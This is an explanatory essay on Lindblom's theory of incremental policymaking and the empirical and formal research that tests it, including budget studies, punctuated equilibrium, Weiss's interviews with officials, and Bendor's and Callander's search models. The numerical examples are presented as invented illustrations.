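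The RAND economists made a similar point about weapons. A military planner who wants a new aircraft can specify the whole machine in advance and make every part fit, or can let several teams try different designs and put off the final specification until they know more. If three teams each have an even chance of producing a design that works, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − ½ × ½ × ½, or 87.5 per cent. If failing to get an aircraft would be very damaging, the two extra teams may be worth the money even though only one design is needed.

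Hirschman's work strengthens Lindblom's by explaining what makes someone take up a neglected matter, which the highway example leaves somewhat unclear. A lopsided policy creates a shortage, and the people who suffer from the shortage complain. Once a country has many cars and few good roads, drivers and carmakers will demand roads without any planner having to foresee the need.

However, this works best for needs that people share and whose neglect they feel quickly. An irrigation programme that slowly empties an underground reservoir causes no shortage until the wells run dry, and in the meantime farmers come to depend on the water. Pressure can also produce the wrong remedy. Drivers stuck in traffic tend to ask for wider roads, even where better trains would help them more.

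Ellerman applied Hirschman's argument to the World Bank, which often attached a long list of required reforms to a loan. He thought a government capable of meeting the whole list would hardly need it, and he preferred to find reforms that people in the country had already begun and help them spread. His paper belongs to a later debate, but its reasoning is much the same as Lindblom's objection to comprehensive planning.

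### Scientists, and what everyone is trained to miss

Science is the most attractive model for a system of separate analysts. No central authority divides the work among physicists, yet they build on each other's results and correct many of each other's mistakes. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, described this as a community that coordinates itself, and the comparison with science is among the ideas Lindblom borrowed.

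In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi compares scientists to many helpers trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Giving each helper a separate heap of pieces to work on alone would be useless, because few of the pieces in any heap would fit together. The helpers do best when they work on the puzzle in sight of one another, so that each can respond whenever somebody else fits a piece. Scientists do the same when they adjust their efforts to the results that others have already achieved.

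Many policy analysts are more like the helpers with separate heaps. A developers' lobby may keep its housing study confidential unless the findings suit it, and a ministry may not publish its forecasts until it has decided. Analysts also lack the common aim and common standards for judging results that Polanyi thought scientists share. Political opponents do have a motive to find mistakes in each other's work, which partly takes the place of common standards. But when the charity and the finance ministry disagree about the cost of an eviction, there may be nobody whose judgement both accept.

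Common standards may lead everyone to investigate similar things, even when no one is in overall command. Jacobs points out that Polanyi's scientists are not very free, because professional opinion rules out many lines of investigation before anyone starts on them, and a few senior people strongly influence appointments, publications and funds.

This is a serious problem for Lindblom's argument. Suppose that six bodies study a road scheme, and each has an even chance of overlooking any given harm. If their oversights are independent, all six will miss only one harm in 64, or 1.6 per cent. But suppose that one harm in five is something that nobody trained in the usual way would look for. All six will then miss those harms and one in 64 of the rest, or about 21 per cent of all harms. Using twelve bodies instead would lower this only to 20 per cent. The city would do better to replace one of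 the six with a body whose analysts were trained differently.

Traffic forecasting could easily go wrong in this way. Suppose every transport economist has learned to assume that a new road changes the routes people take but not how many journeys they make. The highway department, the toll-road authority, the motorists' association and the university will then all overestimate how much the road will relieve congestion. They may sincerely and fiercely disagree about everything else, and a minister who sees all four agree on this figure will naturally trust it.

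Lindblom's own remark about shared ignorance in Congress counts against relying on many analysts who think alike. Returning to the problem gives some protection, because forecasters of any training can see that something is wrong when the road fills up in two years instead of twenty. People outside the profession also help, since a bus driver or a resident may know that everybody started driving to the new supermarket. Researchers have since used formal models to study how much variety a group of problem-solvers needs.

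### What has to go right

An analyst who leaves something out on the ground that others will deal with it is justified only if four conditions hold. Someone whom the policy affects, or who cares about those affected, must notice the harm. That person or group must be able to pay for any study needed to show its cause. Decision makers must listen. The government must then still be able to undo the harm, or at least stop it.

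These conditions give very different results for different omissions when applied to the highway programme. The entries below are judgements about a typical case, not findings.

| What the planners ignored | Who notices, and when | Can they pay for a study? | Do officials listen? | Can the government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower profits on toll roads | The toll-road authorities, at once | Easily | Usually | Yes, by compensating them |
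| Homes in the path of the road | The residents, when surveyors arrive | Seldom | Sometimes | Not once the houses are gone |
| More road deaths | Statisticians, after some years | Public bodies and insurers can | Eventually | It can make later roads safer |
| Fewer people at church | Churches, perhaps a decade later | Some of them | Sometimes | Partly |

The best-protected value on the list is the profit of an organisation that already has lawyers and accountants. It also has the least need for an outside analyst, because the organisation can see the loss in its own books.

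An omission is corrected only if all four conditions hold. If each held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41 per cent of cases. In practice they are not independent, because a group that can afford analysts also tends to notice harm sooner and is more likely to be listened to. This makes all four likelier to hold at once, so the system probably corrects more than 41 per cent of omissions in this example. But it also means that the uncorrected omissions repeatedly harm the same people.

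An analyst can use the conditions to check her own omissions. The official planning a road can safely leave toll-road profits to the toll-road authorities. She should look at the houses herself, or at least tell the residents before the route is fixed, because otherwise they will find out too late.

### Bergson's doubt

Abram Bergson doubted that an official could safely leave neglected matters to others. Part of Lindblom's reply is the highway example, in which other people take up the neglected values, sometimes years later. This answers the objection that omissions prove the system irrational, but Bergson's official still needs to know whether a particular omission is safe.

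Elsewhere in the chapter Lindblom came closer to answering him. He wrote that when mutual adjustment among decision-makers works better, analysts can justify omissions in more circumstances. He also admitted that, for lack of research, nobody could yet say when adjustment works well enough. He compared this to economics, where the distinction between workable and unworkable competition is valid even though economists cannot agree on which actual markets fall on which side.

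The comparison is fair, but Bergson still has a strong case. An economist should be cautious about trusting a market's prices without knowing whether the market is competitive. Likewise, an official should be cautious about ignoring something when she cannot say whether anyone else is watching for it. So on Lindblom's own account, she should give some attention to the system around her as well as to her own part of the problem.

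### Colm and the general interest

Gerhard Colm objected that Lindblom's account left out the general interest. He worried that readers would take its forms of coordination as a complete list, and as a recommendation. He agreed that people often pursue their own interests in politics. For example, residents who want a sewer in their street don't need to argue that it would be good for the nation. His objection applied particularly to national programmes, whose supporters have to win over people who have different interests or no stake in the programme.

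Lindblom's text allows a better answer to Colm than Colm seems to have expected. Lindblom's partisans have values that differ from other people's, but they need not be selfish. Colm's voter who supports a school bond although he has no children at school is a partisan for his own idea of a good town. Lindblom also argued that the search for allies puts pressure on group leaders to redefine what their group wants so that it fits with what others want. He borrowed from Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on management, the idea that this can sometimes integrate interests instead of merely compromising between them. A defence manufacturer looking for votes will then end up talking about the country's safety, much as Colm said. Colm partly accepted this when he conceded that partisans are, to a large extent, adjusting their different conceptions of the general interest.

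He thought disagreement was no reason to give up the concept, and remarked that nobody would leave the prince out of a performance of *Hamlet* because critics interpret him differently. Lindblom could reply that a legislature can pass a bill without choosing an interpretation, though a theatre company eventually has to choose one.

Two parts of the objection still hold. The first concerns interests that are large in total but tiny for each person. Suppose a tariff costs 30 million people £2 a year each and gives 2,000 firms £20,000 each. The public loses £60 million and the firms gain £40 million, but nobody will pay for a study to save £2, and hardly anyone will notice the loss. Someone whose job is to ask about the general interest would find the loss with a little arithmetic. Lindblom could accept such a person as one more participant, like the audit office in the benefit example, but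 the system would then depend on someone doing what Colm asked for.

The other concerns people who can't take part. Colm asked how unborn generations could express their preferences about programmes that will affect them. They can't notice the harm, pay for a study or threaten to withdraw their support. Many living people speak for them, but they have to care about the future for its own sake, because nobody from the future will reward them. Lindblom's chapter doesn't explain why enough people would do this.

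### Designing the machinery

Lindblom thought that mutual adjustment worked well only under some arrangements. He argued that reason "runs out" and that people should use what they have of it to build institutions that require less of it. His advice on designing institutions follows from this argument, though he presented much of it as speculation.

Lindblom's most surprising suggestion was that governments should sometimes assign closely connected problems to different agencies, so that the agencies negotiate over the connections instead of one agency coordinating them. The usual advice is to put problems that strongly affect each other in one agency and separate those that don't. He also thought it might be worth handing different aspects of a problem to partisan groups, even when everyone agreed on values, if the problem was too complex for any one person or committee to grasp.

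Lindblom applied the same thinking to the federal budget. He doubted that the President should strongly recommend a single comprehensive budget to Congress, and proposed keeping it as a reference document that would be revised often. Congress would vote money for a few agencies at a time, throughout the year, and let many existing programmes renew automatically. A member of Congress could usefully ask each department for a short list of programmes at the edge of its budget and specialise in comparing these across departments. Lindblom thought conflict between the President and Congress was valuable within limits, but he did not say what the limits were.

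Parking and buses illustrate the case for separating linked problems. If one director controls both, she can set the parking price and the number of buses in an afternoon, without the swings back and forth. But she also decides privately how far drivers should give way to passengers, and her staff will soon learn which conclusions she prefers. With two offices, each has a reason to collect facts the other would leave out, and their disagreement becomes public, so the night-shift nurse has some chance of hearing about it.

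This arrangement causes delay and duplicated work, and the offices may overreact to each other. The more strongly the problems interact, the more the two offices can bring to light, but the less likely their separate adjustments are to settle. Lindblom's "sometimes" is therefore important. Separation makes most sense when the two offices can take small steps and easily reverse them, as with a parking charge. For a dam, where one decision fixes the result for a century, the agencies would have to make their adjustments on paper before construction begins, and the people who live in the valley would have to take part.

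## Do governments and analysts actually work this way?

Braybrooke and Lindblom were partly describing how capable people already worked, and that description could be wrong. It is hard to check because governments mostly publish outcomes, and the size of a policy change doesn't show how anyone analysed it.

The description contains several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Records of spending and legislation over several decades can show whether policy mostly changes by small steps. To learn whether analysts compare only a few options close to present policy, researchers have to read internal papers, watch analysts at work or interview them about what they considered and rejected. They have to follow one problem through several rounds to see whether analysts correct their mistakes. To test whether other people take up the consequences an analyst ignores, they have to start from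 those consequences and find out who noticed them, if anyone did. Researchers have studied budgets far more than the other evidence, since governments publish them every year in figures that are easy to compare.

### Agency budgets

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave an account of federal budgeting in 1964 that was close to Lindblom's. Officials treated last year's allocation as an agency's "base", and expected agencies to share any increase fairly evenly. In 1966 Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Wildavsky turned this account into equations and tested them on the budgets of 56 non-defence agencies between 1947 and 1963. The simplest version was:

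Rₜ = βAₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

Aₜ = αRₜ + ηₜ

Here R is what the agency requests in a year, A is what Congress appropriates, and ξ and η are random variations. If β is 1.08 and α is 0.95, an agency that received $100 million last year asks for $108 million and gets $102.6 million. Each side applies one rule of thumb to one figure. Rules of this kind closely fitted most agencies' budgets, as long as the percentages could change in certain years, and the article became the standard evidence for incremental budgeting.

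The close fit is weaker evidence of incremental budgeting than it appears. If an agency's budget rose by 20 per cent one year, fell by 5 per cent the next, and kept alternating for 16 years, its changes would not be steady. Yet the previous year's budget would still account for about 85 per cent of the variation in the next year's, because the agency would end up nearly three times as large as it began. Two quantities that both grow over time are usually highly correlated, however officials make their decisions.

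An agency's total budget can also hide big changes in its programmes. If an agency with $400 million closes a $50 million programme and opens a $58 million one, its budget rises by 2 per cent. Peter Natchez and Irvin Bupp examined the Atomic Energy Commission's programmes in 1973 and found that its priorities had changed considerably while its overall budget looked stable. Other critics complained that researchers used "incremental" to mean several things, including the size of a change and the way officials arrived at it.

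The theory also assumed settled roles, in which agencies asked for more and congressional committees trimmed their requests. Malachowski, Bookheimer and Lowery (1987), in *The Theory of the Budgetary Process*, credited the theory with unusual success but reported two problems that had developed over the previous decade. Researchers had found reasons to reconsider the effect of party politics on budgets, and the roles had changed a good deal.

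In *Bounded Rationality in Budgetary Research*, Padgett (1980) compared the 1966 model with a rival theory from the same tradition, which he called serial judgment. In this theory, an official considers a limited number of distinct options in order and assesses them by informal judgement. Padgett used domestic budget data from the internal planning documents of the President's budget office under Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson, and serial judgment fitted the data better.

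Suppose a budget examiner has to cut a programme. She considers a 2 per cent cut, then 5, 15 and 50 per cent, and finally closing the programme, and she stops at the first option that seems adequate. If each of the first four has a 70 per cent chance of seeming adequate, 91 per cent of programmes will lose no more than 5 per cent of their money, but 2.7 per cent will lose half of it or more. She uses the same method every time, so drastic cuts can happen without a crisis or a change of government. Padgett concluded that occasional radical and even "catastrophic" changes are a normal product of routine budgeting.

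This finding counts against the 1966 equations much more than against Lindblom's picture of the analyst. Padgett's official considers few options, starts near present policy and does not try to rank every value, but she will look further when the nearby options seem inadequate. Her method is therefore broader than simple incremental analysis, which would have limited her to the small cuts.

The economists De Palma, Myers and Papageorgiou also argue, in *Imperfect Public Choice* (2022), that a model of bounded rationality is necessary to capture incremental budgeting as it really happens. They model governments that make choices one after another, look only a short way ahead and make errors. Padgett's evidence about officials' reasoning is more direct, because he tested his theory against what budget officials wrote down for their own use.

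### Long calm and sudden jumps

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed a different account of policy change, punctuated equilibrium, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). The name comes from a theory in palaeontology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. Most of the time, a small community of officials, legislators and interest groups runs a policy and agrees on what it is for, while others pay little attention. Then outsiders take an interest, often because they have come to see the subject differently. More attention brings in more participants, who attract still more attention, and the policy may change greatly within a few years. American nuclear power is their best-known case. In the 1950s most people thought of it as cheap, modern energy, and its supporters largely controlled the policy. That control collapsed after opponents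 made safety the issue and took their case to regulators, courts and state governments.

If policy changes in this way, a long record of budgets should contain many tiny changes, a few enormous ones and few in between. Statisticians call such a distribution leptokurtic, meaning that it has a tall peak and fat tails. The table shows 1,000 invented yearly changes in programme budgets under two patterns. In both, the average change is zero and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 10 percentage points.

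| Size of the yearly change, up or down | Bell curve | Tall peak and fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 per cent | 383 | 827 |
| 5 to 30 per cent | 614 | 141 |
| Over 30 per cent | 3 | 32 |

Most programmes in the right-hand column barely change in a given year, but changes of more than 30 per cent are about ten times as common as under the bell curve. Kurtosis, the usual measure of this shape, is 3 for any bell curve and about 25 for the right-hand column.

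Actual budgets look like the right-hand column. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) collected the yearly inflation-adjusted percentage changes in American federal budget categories from 1947 to 2003. The typical category grew by about 4 per cent a year, so the distribution peaked a little above zero. A few categories grew so much in a single year that the standard deviation of the raw changes was 343 per cent. Jones and Baumgartner also cited studies that found the same shape in American city budgets, the British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and Texas school district spending.

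"A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets" (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) compared several European and North American democracies. It found distributions of budget changes with tall peaks and fat tails in both parliamentary and presidential systems, and in both national and local budgets. In most countries, increases were more punctuated than cuts. Local budgets were less punctuated than national ones, and the differences between countries matched differences in their formal institutions.

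The "law" in their title was a power law. Under a power law, each doubling in the size of a change divides its frequency by the same number. If changes of over 20 per cent are a quarter as common as changes of over 10 per cent, changes of over 40 per cent are a quarter as common as changes of over 20 per cent. Under a bell curve, large changes become rare much faster. Researchers often look for power laws by plotting size and frequency on logarithmic scales and checking for a straight line. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warned in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that these plots can mislead. Breunig and Jones had both worked on the 2009 article. Their warning weakens the claim that budgets follow one simple mathematical law. It weakens the finding that large changes are too common for a bell curve much less, because several other distributions also have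 fat tails.

### What the jumps contradict

Lindblom wrote in 1959 that democracies change their policies almost entirely by small adjustments, and that "Policy does not move in leaps and bounds." The budget record contradicts the quoted sentence. It is more consistent with the claim that most changes are small, but counting changes can understate how much the large ones matter. If the programmes in the table are all the same size, the 32 largest changes in the right-hand column are about 3 per cent of the changes but account for about a third of all the movement in spending.

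Jones and Baumgartner went further and concluded that incrementalism could not be the right model of how governments decide. They treat an incremental policy as last year's policy plus a random adjustment. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences tends to follow a bell curve as long as none of them dominates. They argue that officials cannot be deciding incrementally, because budget changes don't follow a bell curve.

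The central limit theorem applies to sums, so yearly changes will form a bell curve only if each one adds up many separate influences. Jones and Baumgartner recognised this as a hidden assumption of the incremental model, but Lindblom never made it. His analyst looks at a few considerations, and one of them can easily dominate.

The other weakness is that mixing calm and volatile programmes can produce fat tails even when each programme follows a bell curve. The right-hand column of the table is such a mixture, with 900 changes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points and 100 from one with a standard deviation of 30. Jones and Baumgartner had to pool many budget categories because each had only a few decades of data. Pooling can hide differences between categories. The overall distributions for Denmark and the United States look alike, even though spending categories within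 each country behave quite differently.

The same reasoning also counts against the comprehensive method. Jones and Baumgartner considered how a sensible government would respond to plentiful but unreliable information. It would combine many indicators, weight each by its relevance and reliability, and adjust policy to the total. Because that total combines many influences, the resulting changes would also tend towards a bell curve. A bell curve would therefore have been poor evidence that officials were muddling through, and its absence suggests that governments don't weigh all the evidence by its relevance and reliability either.

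Jones and Baumgartner's own explanation is that governments process information disproportionately. Attention is scarce, so officials ignore a problem for a long time and then respond to it all at once. Plenty of information had pointed to trouble in the occupation of Iraq before the photographs from Abu Ghraib prison appeared, but American policymakers had treated the abuse of prisoners as irrelevant. The photographs quickly drew their attention to it. Jones and Baumgartner keep Lindblom's premise that minds are limited but drop his expectation that frequent small corrections will usually follow. Serial analysis requires officials to return to a problem regularly, but in Jones and Baumgartner's explanation they return when something forces them to.

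Brazil provides a little evidence on whether more voices lead to earlier corrections. Rey and Epp (2015) found that its budget changes became modestly less punctuated as the country became a democracy. They attributed this to a democracy's greater capacity to process information and its wider range of priorities, which fits Lindblom's argument that many watchers notice what a few would miss. But this is one country, and much else about its economy changed in the same decades, including inflation that had made budget figures hard to compare. Rey and Epp also found great variety among 26 OECD countries and called for more data on non-democracies.

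### Officials on their own work

Budget figures show very little about how officials reasoned. Bromiley and Crecine's *Budget Development in OMB* draws on observations of officials at work. These officials relied on a series of "aids to calculation", shortcuts of the kind Wildavsky had described. Bromiley and Crecine found that budgeting in practice, at any level of government, differs greatly from the procedures the normative literature prescribes. This supports the claim that officials simplify, which few people now dispute. It is less clear from such observations whether officials simplify in the particular ways Braybrooke and Lindblom listed.

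The American sociologist Carol Weiss, with Michael Bucuvalas and Laurie Bauman, interviewed 155 people in senior positions in federal, state and local mental health agencies about how they used social science research. *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion*, by Weiss, reports their answers to whether they consciously used it in reaching decisions. Eleven per cent said they never did, and one of them called it "garbage". Another 22 per cent said they did not use it consciously but thought it affected them. Ten per cent said they used it all the time but could not describe how, 50 per cent described general uses such as keeping up with the field, and only 7 per cent could give a fairly specific use.

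A federal official in that 7 per cent said data had shown that most alcoholics could be treated as out-patients, and his institute had shifted its emphasis accordingly. Cases like his come closest to the comprehensive method, in which research supplies an answer. Far more often, officials absorbed findings along with news, conversations and experience, and could no longer separate the findings from the rest. Weiss called this knowledge creep.

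The interviews also support Lindblom's view of analysis as a means of persuasion. Weiss asked officials when they looked for research, and 15 per cent mentioned wanting evidence to support a position, often in a dispute over money. One said, "The one time where I give a damn about references is Congressional." Others searched when entering an unfamiliar field or facing an expensive decision. Officials who rely on experience for routine matters and look for studies when experience runs out are behaving much as the branch method would suggest, since small changes to a familiar policy need less theory than a new programme does.

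Weiss's most unexpected finding was that many of these officials did not think they made decisions. In trial interviews, being asked about their decisions made officials so uncomfortable that the researchers asked about the main functions of their jobs instead. Officials said they advised, drafted, met, trained and drew up budgets. Federal officials thought Congress or the local agencies made the real decisions. State officials saw themselves as a channel for money, and local directors felt that everyone else's rules left them no room to decide.

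Policy nevertheless took shape, through a process Weiss called decision accretion. She describes a local programme that rings a federal agency to ask what to do when it has more applicants than places. A staff member gives off-the-cuff advice. Within a few weeks three more cities ring with similar questions, the staff repeat the advice, and it becomes policy. In another of her examples, a town adopts strict environmental rules to protect its open spaces, which also keeps out poorer families, an effect nobody had discussed.

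Accretion has the small steps and scattered offices of disjointed incrementalism but lacks most of the analysis. Unlike Lindblom's administrator, the member of staff on the telephone does not compare options or plan to return to the question. In Lindblom's 1979 terms, these omissions are accidental.

The officials' modesty about their own influence could also weaken the division of labour that the strategy depends on. Weiss found people at every level who thought the important choices were made elsewhere. If they all act on that belief, each will leave a neglected matter to the others and nobody will take it up.

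The interviews have limits as evidence. They covered one policy field in the 1970s, and Weiss asked about the use of research, not which options officials had compared. People may also forget or underrate their own choices, and Weiss observed that officials were more aware of other people's power than of their own. *Social scientists and decision makers look at the usefulness of mental health research* (Weiss and Weiss, 1981) compared the 155 decision-makers with 100 social scientists. The two groups judged research in much the same ways, contrary to what the social scientists expected. That makes it less likely that officials neglected studies simply because they had different standards.

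Between 2015 and 2017, researchers interviewed 123 American state legislators in person and compared their accounts of using research with the predictions of four prominent theories. According to the William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use*, researchers who rely only on existing theories may miss contributions that legislators consider important. If so, studies built on those theories may underestimate how much analysis reaches a legislature.

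### Policies that pile up

Budgets are a poor guide to rules that cost the government little. A ministry can add a reporting requirement for employers every few months without visibly affecting its spending. Christian Adam, Steffen Hurka, Christoph Knill and Yves Steinebach have studied this kind of growth, which they call policy accumulation: governments adopt new policies faster than they end old ones. Their *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* argues that democracies gain legitimacy by responding to what people demand, and that responding inevitably makes policies accumulate.

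"Inevitably" seems a little strong, since people sometimes demand repeals. But there is more pressure to add rules than to remove them. When a group asks for a new protection, its members know exactly what they will gain, and they will object if anyone later tries to remove it. The burden of adding one more rule to several hundred is spread thinly over everyone who has to follow or enforce them.

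Accumulation casts doubt on the claim that analysts correct their mistakes by returning to a problem. The benefits analyst in the employment ministry added two weeks to the limit, then took one away when the results disappointed her. If governments mostly add measures, her second step was unusual. A typical ministry would have kept the 28-week limit, introduced the faster payment, added the checks on risky claims, and left all three in place. Each step would have been small, so a researcher looking only at size would have counted them all as good examples of incrementalism.

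Lindblom's expectation that small steps will be predictable also becomes less safe as rules accumulate and existing policy becomes too complicated for anyone to know well. Suppose a government has 100 environmental rules, adopts 12 a year and repeals two. After thirty years it has 400, and the number of pairs that might interfere with each other has grown from 4,950 to 79,800. Most pairs won't interact, but an analyst who wants to add a rule has four times as many to check it against.

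Adam, Hurka and colleagues (2022) argue in *On democratic intelligence and failure* that the long dispute over the virtues and vices of Lindblom's incrementalism neglects how politics and policy have changed. They point to rising political fragmentation and policy accumulation. This is a useful correction to both sides, who have often argued as though small steps were either wise or unwise in general. A method that served a government with few rules and a handful of parties may serve it less well two generations later, when it has more of both, even if its analysts reason as before.

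Some governments now have official procedures for revisiting laws. *Institutionalized Policy Evaluation within the Democratic System* (2025) describes official feedback platforms on which experts, politicians, trade unions, lobby groups and sometimes citizens recommend revising or cancelling existing laws. These platforms have spread across policy areas, particularly climate policy, where they support repeated review of regulations and standards. They combine serial analysis with work by many partisans, and unlike most lobbying they explicitly invite proposals to cancel something. Their existence shows that governments see a need for organised correction. Researchers would have to count how many of the recommended cancellations became law to find out whether the platforms provide it.

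## Does the strategy find good policies?

Even if every government made policy by small, repeated comparisons, the resulting policies might still be poor. This is hard to judge from history, because there is no record of how untried policies would have turned out. Researchers have therefore built models in which they invent all the options, give each one a value, and measure how close a searcher comes to the best. The results apply only to situations that resemble the models' assumptions.

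### Stopping too soon

Suppose a government can choose among five policies in a row, each a small step from the next, worth 3, 5, 4, 6 and 9. An analyst who starts from the first and considers only neighbouring policies moves from 3 to 5. From there she can go back to 3 or on to 4. Both are worse, so she stops and never reaches the policy worth 9. This is local search, and the policy worth 5 is a local optimum, better than its neighbours but worse than a more distant option.

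Serial analysis helps an analyst who predicted wrongly, but this analyst made no mistakes. If she returns next year, she will find the same two inferior neighbours. She would get past the dip if she looked two steps ahead, because from 5 she would see the 6. She would also get past it by accepting the policy worth 4 for a while, but an analyst who sees only one step ahead has no reason to recommend that.

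Her starting point matters too. If the country had begun with the third policy, she would have preferred 6 to 5 and gone on to 9. If all five starting points are equally likely, local search reaches the best policy three times in five.

If the five policies were worth 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9, she would reach the best one from any starting point. Some real choices, such as how often to inspect restaurants, probably look like this. Dips are more likely when the parts of a policy work only in combination. Moving a tenth of a country's drivers to the other side of the road, for example, would be worse than moving none, even if moving all of them would be an improvement.

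### Adding analysts and adding votes

Several analysts may find what one misses, just as developing three rival aircraft designs is more likely to produce a good one than developing a single design. If each of three analysts has an independent 0.3 chance of finding a good solution, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7³, about 0.66. For n analysts who each succeed independently with probability p, this probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The gains shrink quickly. In this example, a second analyst adds 0.21 to the chance of success and a tenth adds about 0.01.

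If shared training makes all three analysts succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds stays at 0.3. Their results can also be correlated because they live in the same country and so start from the same policy. Three local searchers who begin from the policy worth 3 will all stop at 5, however different their training. If each began from a randomly chosen policy, the chance that at least one reached the policy worth 9 would be 0.94.

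Besides finding good policies, somebody has to adopt them and reject bad ones. Suppose each of three offices independently approves a good reform with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. The chance that a reform passes then depends on how the offices' votes are combined.

| Probability that the government adopts | One office decides | Any of three can adopt | All three must agree | Two of three must agree |
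|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good reform | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| A bad reform | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

If any single office can adopt a reform, having more offices makes it more likely that a bad reform gets through, just as having more analysts makes it more likely that someone finds a good one. Giving every office a veto stops nearly all the bad reforms but also about half the good ones. Only majority rule does better than a single office at both adopting good reforms and stopping bad ones. So the benefit of having many analysts depends partly on the decision rule, which Braybrooke and Lindblom do not specify in their list of features.

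### Bendor's model of muddling through

By the 1990s political scientists had argued over Lindblom's theory for decades without settling much. In *A Model of Muddling Through*, Bendor (1995) tried to revive the debate by formalising the theory to give critics a clearer target. In his model, a decision-maker of limited ability chooses in each period between the present policy and a single alternative that comes from outside.

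Bendor assessed three of Lindblom's claims. The first two, that it helps to attempt a problem repeatedly and to have several decision-makers work on it, hold when policy areas do not conflict or conflict only in certain ways. Both are false under other kinds of conflict that are just as realistic. The third and best-known claim, that small steps are an advantage, has even weaker support and fails in many plausible settings.

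A simple version of such a model, with invented numbers, helps to explain how a claim this modest can fail. Each year a housing department receives one proposal, which is equally likely to make housing one point better or one point worse. The department judges proposals correctly 70 per cent of the time. On average, it adopts a good proposal in 35 years out of 100 and a bad one in 15, so housing improves by 0.2 points a year. Repetition works because the department's judgement is better than chance. If it were right only 40 per cent of the time, repeated attempts would make housing worse by an average of 0.1 points a year.

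Suppose a transport department works in the same way, and every change by one department makes the other's area half a point worse, perhaps because new housing estates overload the roads and new roads take building land. Each department makes a change every other year on average, so housing gains 0.2 points a year from its own decisions and loses 0.25 from transport's, and transport gains and loses the same amounts. Both areas get worse every year, although each department's decisions improve its own area. A second team in each department, handling its own proposals, would double the number of changes and so double the rate of decline. If each change did only 0.3 points of harm to the other area instead of 0.5, both would slowly improve. Repeated changes can therefore still improve both areas when the departments conflict, depending on how much harm each does to the other.

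The claim about small steps depends on a trade-off. An analyst can predict the effects of a small change more accurately, but she gains less from being right. Suppose small proposals raise or lower welfare by one point and she judges 90 per cent of them correctly, while large proposals raise or lower it by five points and she judges only 70 per cent correctly.

| Share of proposals that are improvements | Average gain per small proposal | Average gain per large proposal |
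|---|---|---|
| One in two | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| One in five | 0.1 | −0.5 |

When half of all proposals are improvements, the analyst does better with large ones, even though she misjudges three in ten of them. When only one in five is an improvement, large proposals do harm on average, but small ones still help a little. Lindblom's advice is therefore most convincing where present policy is already good enough that most changes would make it worse, and analysts' limited mental capacity alone does not justify it.

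Bendor's proofs cannot show how often actual governments are in the settings where the claims fail. He judged these settings plausible, but readers can disagree. The model also takes its alternatives as given, whereas somebody in a real ministry has to design them, and that work favours small steps. Bendor's later toolkit, as Stanford GSB describes it, includes local search partly because an option that resembles an existing one is easier to design.

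### Callander's voters

So far the analyst has been able to judge a neighbouring policy, at least roughly, before trying it. Callander (2008), in *Searching for Good Policies*, studied what happens when people learn a policy's effect mainly by adopting it. In each period two candidates propose policies, the winner carries out his proposal, and everyone sees the outcome. Policies and outcomes each lie along a line, and the link between them is a jagged random path (Brownian motion). Voters know the path's average slope and how much it tends to vary around that slope, but they know the exact outcomes only of policies already tried. A change they expect to improve matters may therefore make them worse.

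Suppose the outcome is inflation, measured in points above the rate that the median voter wants, and the policy is how tightly the government controls money. Each step of tightening lowers inflation by m points on average and adds σ² to the variance of the result. The median voter's loss is the square of the distance from her ideal. If inflation is now s points too high, her expected loss from tightening by d steps is

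(s − md)² + σ²d

The first term shrinks as the expected outcome approaches her ideal, and the second grows as policy moves further from what has been tried. The sum is smallest when the expected outcome, s − md, equals σ²/2m, which Callander calls α. If inflation is already within α of her ideal, the median voter prefers to leave policy alone. Both candidates want to win, so both propose the policy she prefers.

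In his simulations Callander set m at 1 and σ² at 4, which makes α equal to 2. If inflation is 10 points too high, the winning candidate tightens by eight steps at once and expects inflation to end up 2 points too high. Staying put would mean a loss of 100. The expected loss from moving is 36, of which 4 comes from the expected 2-point miss and 32 from uncertainty about the outcome, so even cautious voters prefer the large step. Lindblom was right that uncertainty grows with distance from what people know, and Callander's model includes this, but the risk is worth taking when the present policy is bad enough.

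If inflation is only 3 points too high, the winner tightens by one step and again expects 2. The actual result follows a bell curve centred on 2, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Inflation after the first move, in points above the ideal | Probability | What voters want next |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 16% | Accept a slight overshoot, or try something between the two policies |
| 0 to 2 | 34% | Keep the new policy |
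| 2 to 3.25 | 23% | Tighten further |
| Above 3.25 | 27% | Return to the old policy |

Callander describes policymaking in the last row as stuck. After a bad result, tightening further takes a longer and riskier jump, because it must also make up the lost ground. If inflation is now 3.25 points too high, the expected loss from another jump is 9, the same as from going back to the old policy, with inflation 3 points too high. If the result is worse than that, voters go back. They learn nothing new from a policy they have already tried, so they have no reason to leave it again. In more than a quarter of cases, one unlucky experiment ends the search, and the country keeps a policy that everyone knows is not the best.

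When inflation starts 10 points too high, voters give up after the first move only if the result is worse than 26, which almost never happens. Early bad luck is therefore less likely to end the search from a very bad starting point than from a mediocre one. Callander ran 10,000 simulations from each of several starting points, and the search got stuck in between 17 and 50 per cent of them. The median voter's average loss under the final policy rose at first as the starting point got worse, then dropped steeply between starting points of 5 and 10, so societies that began with a fairly bad policy ended up worse off on average than those that began with a very bad one.

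In Callander's model, voters approve bold moves in one direction until a policy overshoots. They then know a policy on each side of what they want, and they search between the two, with each move limited by their earlier choices. Callander concludes that steps should often be large early in the life of an issue and smaller later, whereas Lindblom recommended small steps throughout. In the simulations, voters settled after an average of 1.5 to 4 policy changes, depending on where they began.

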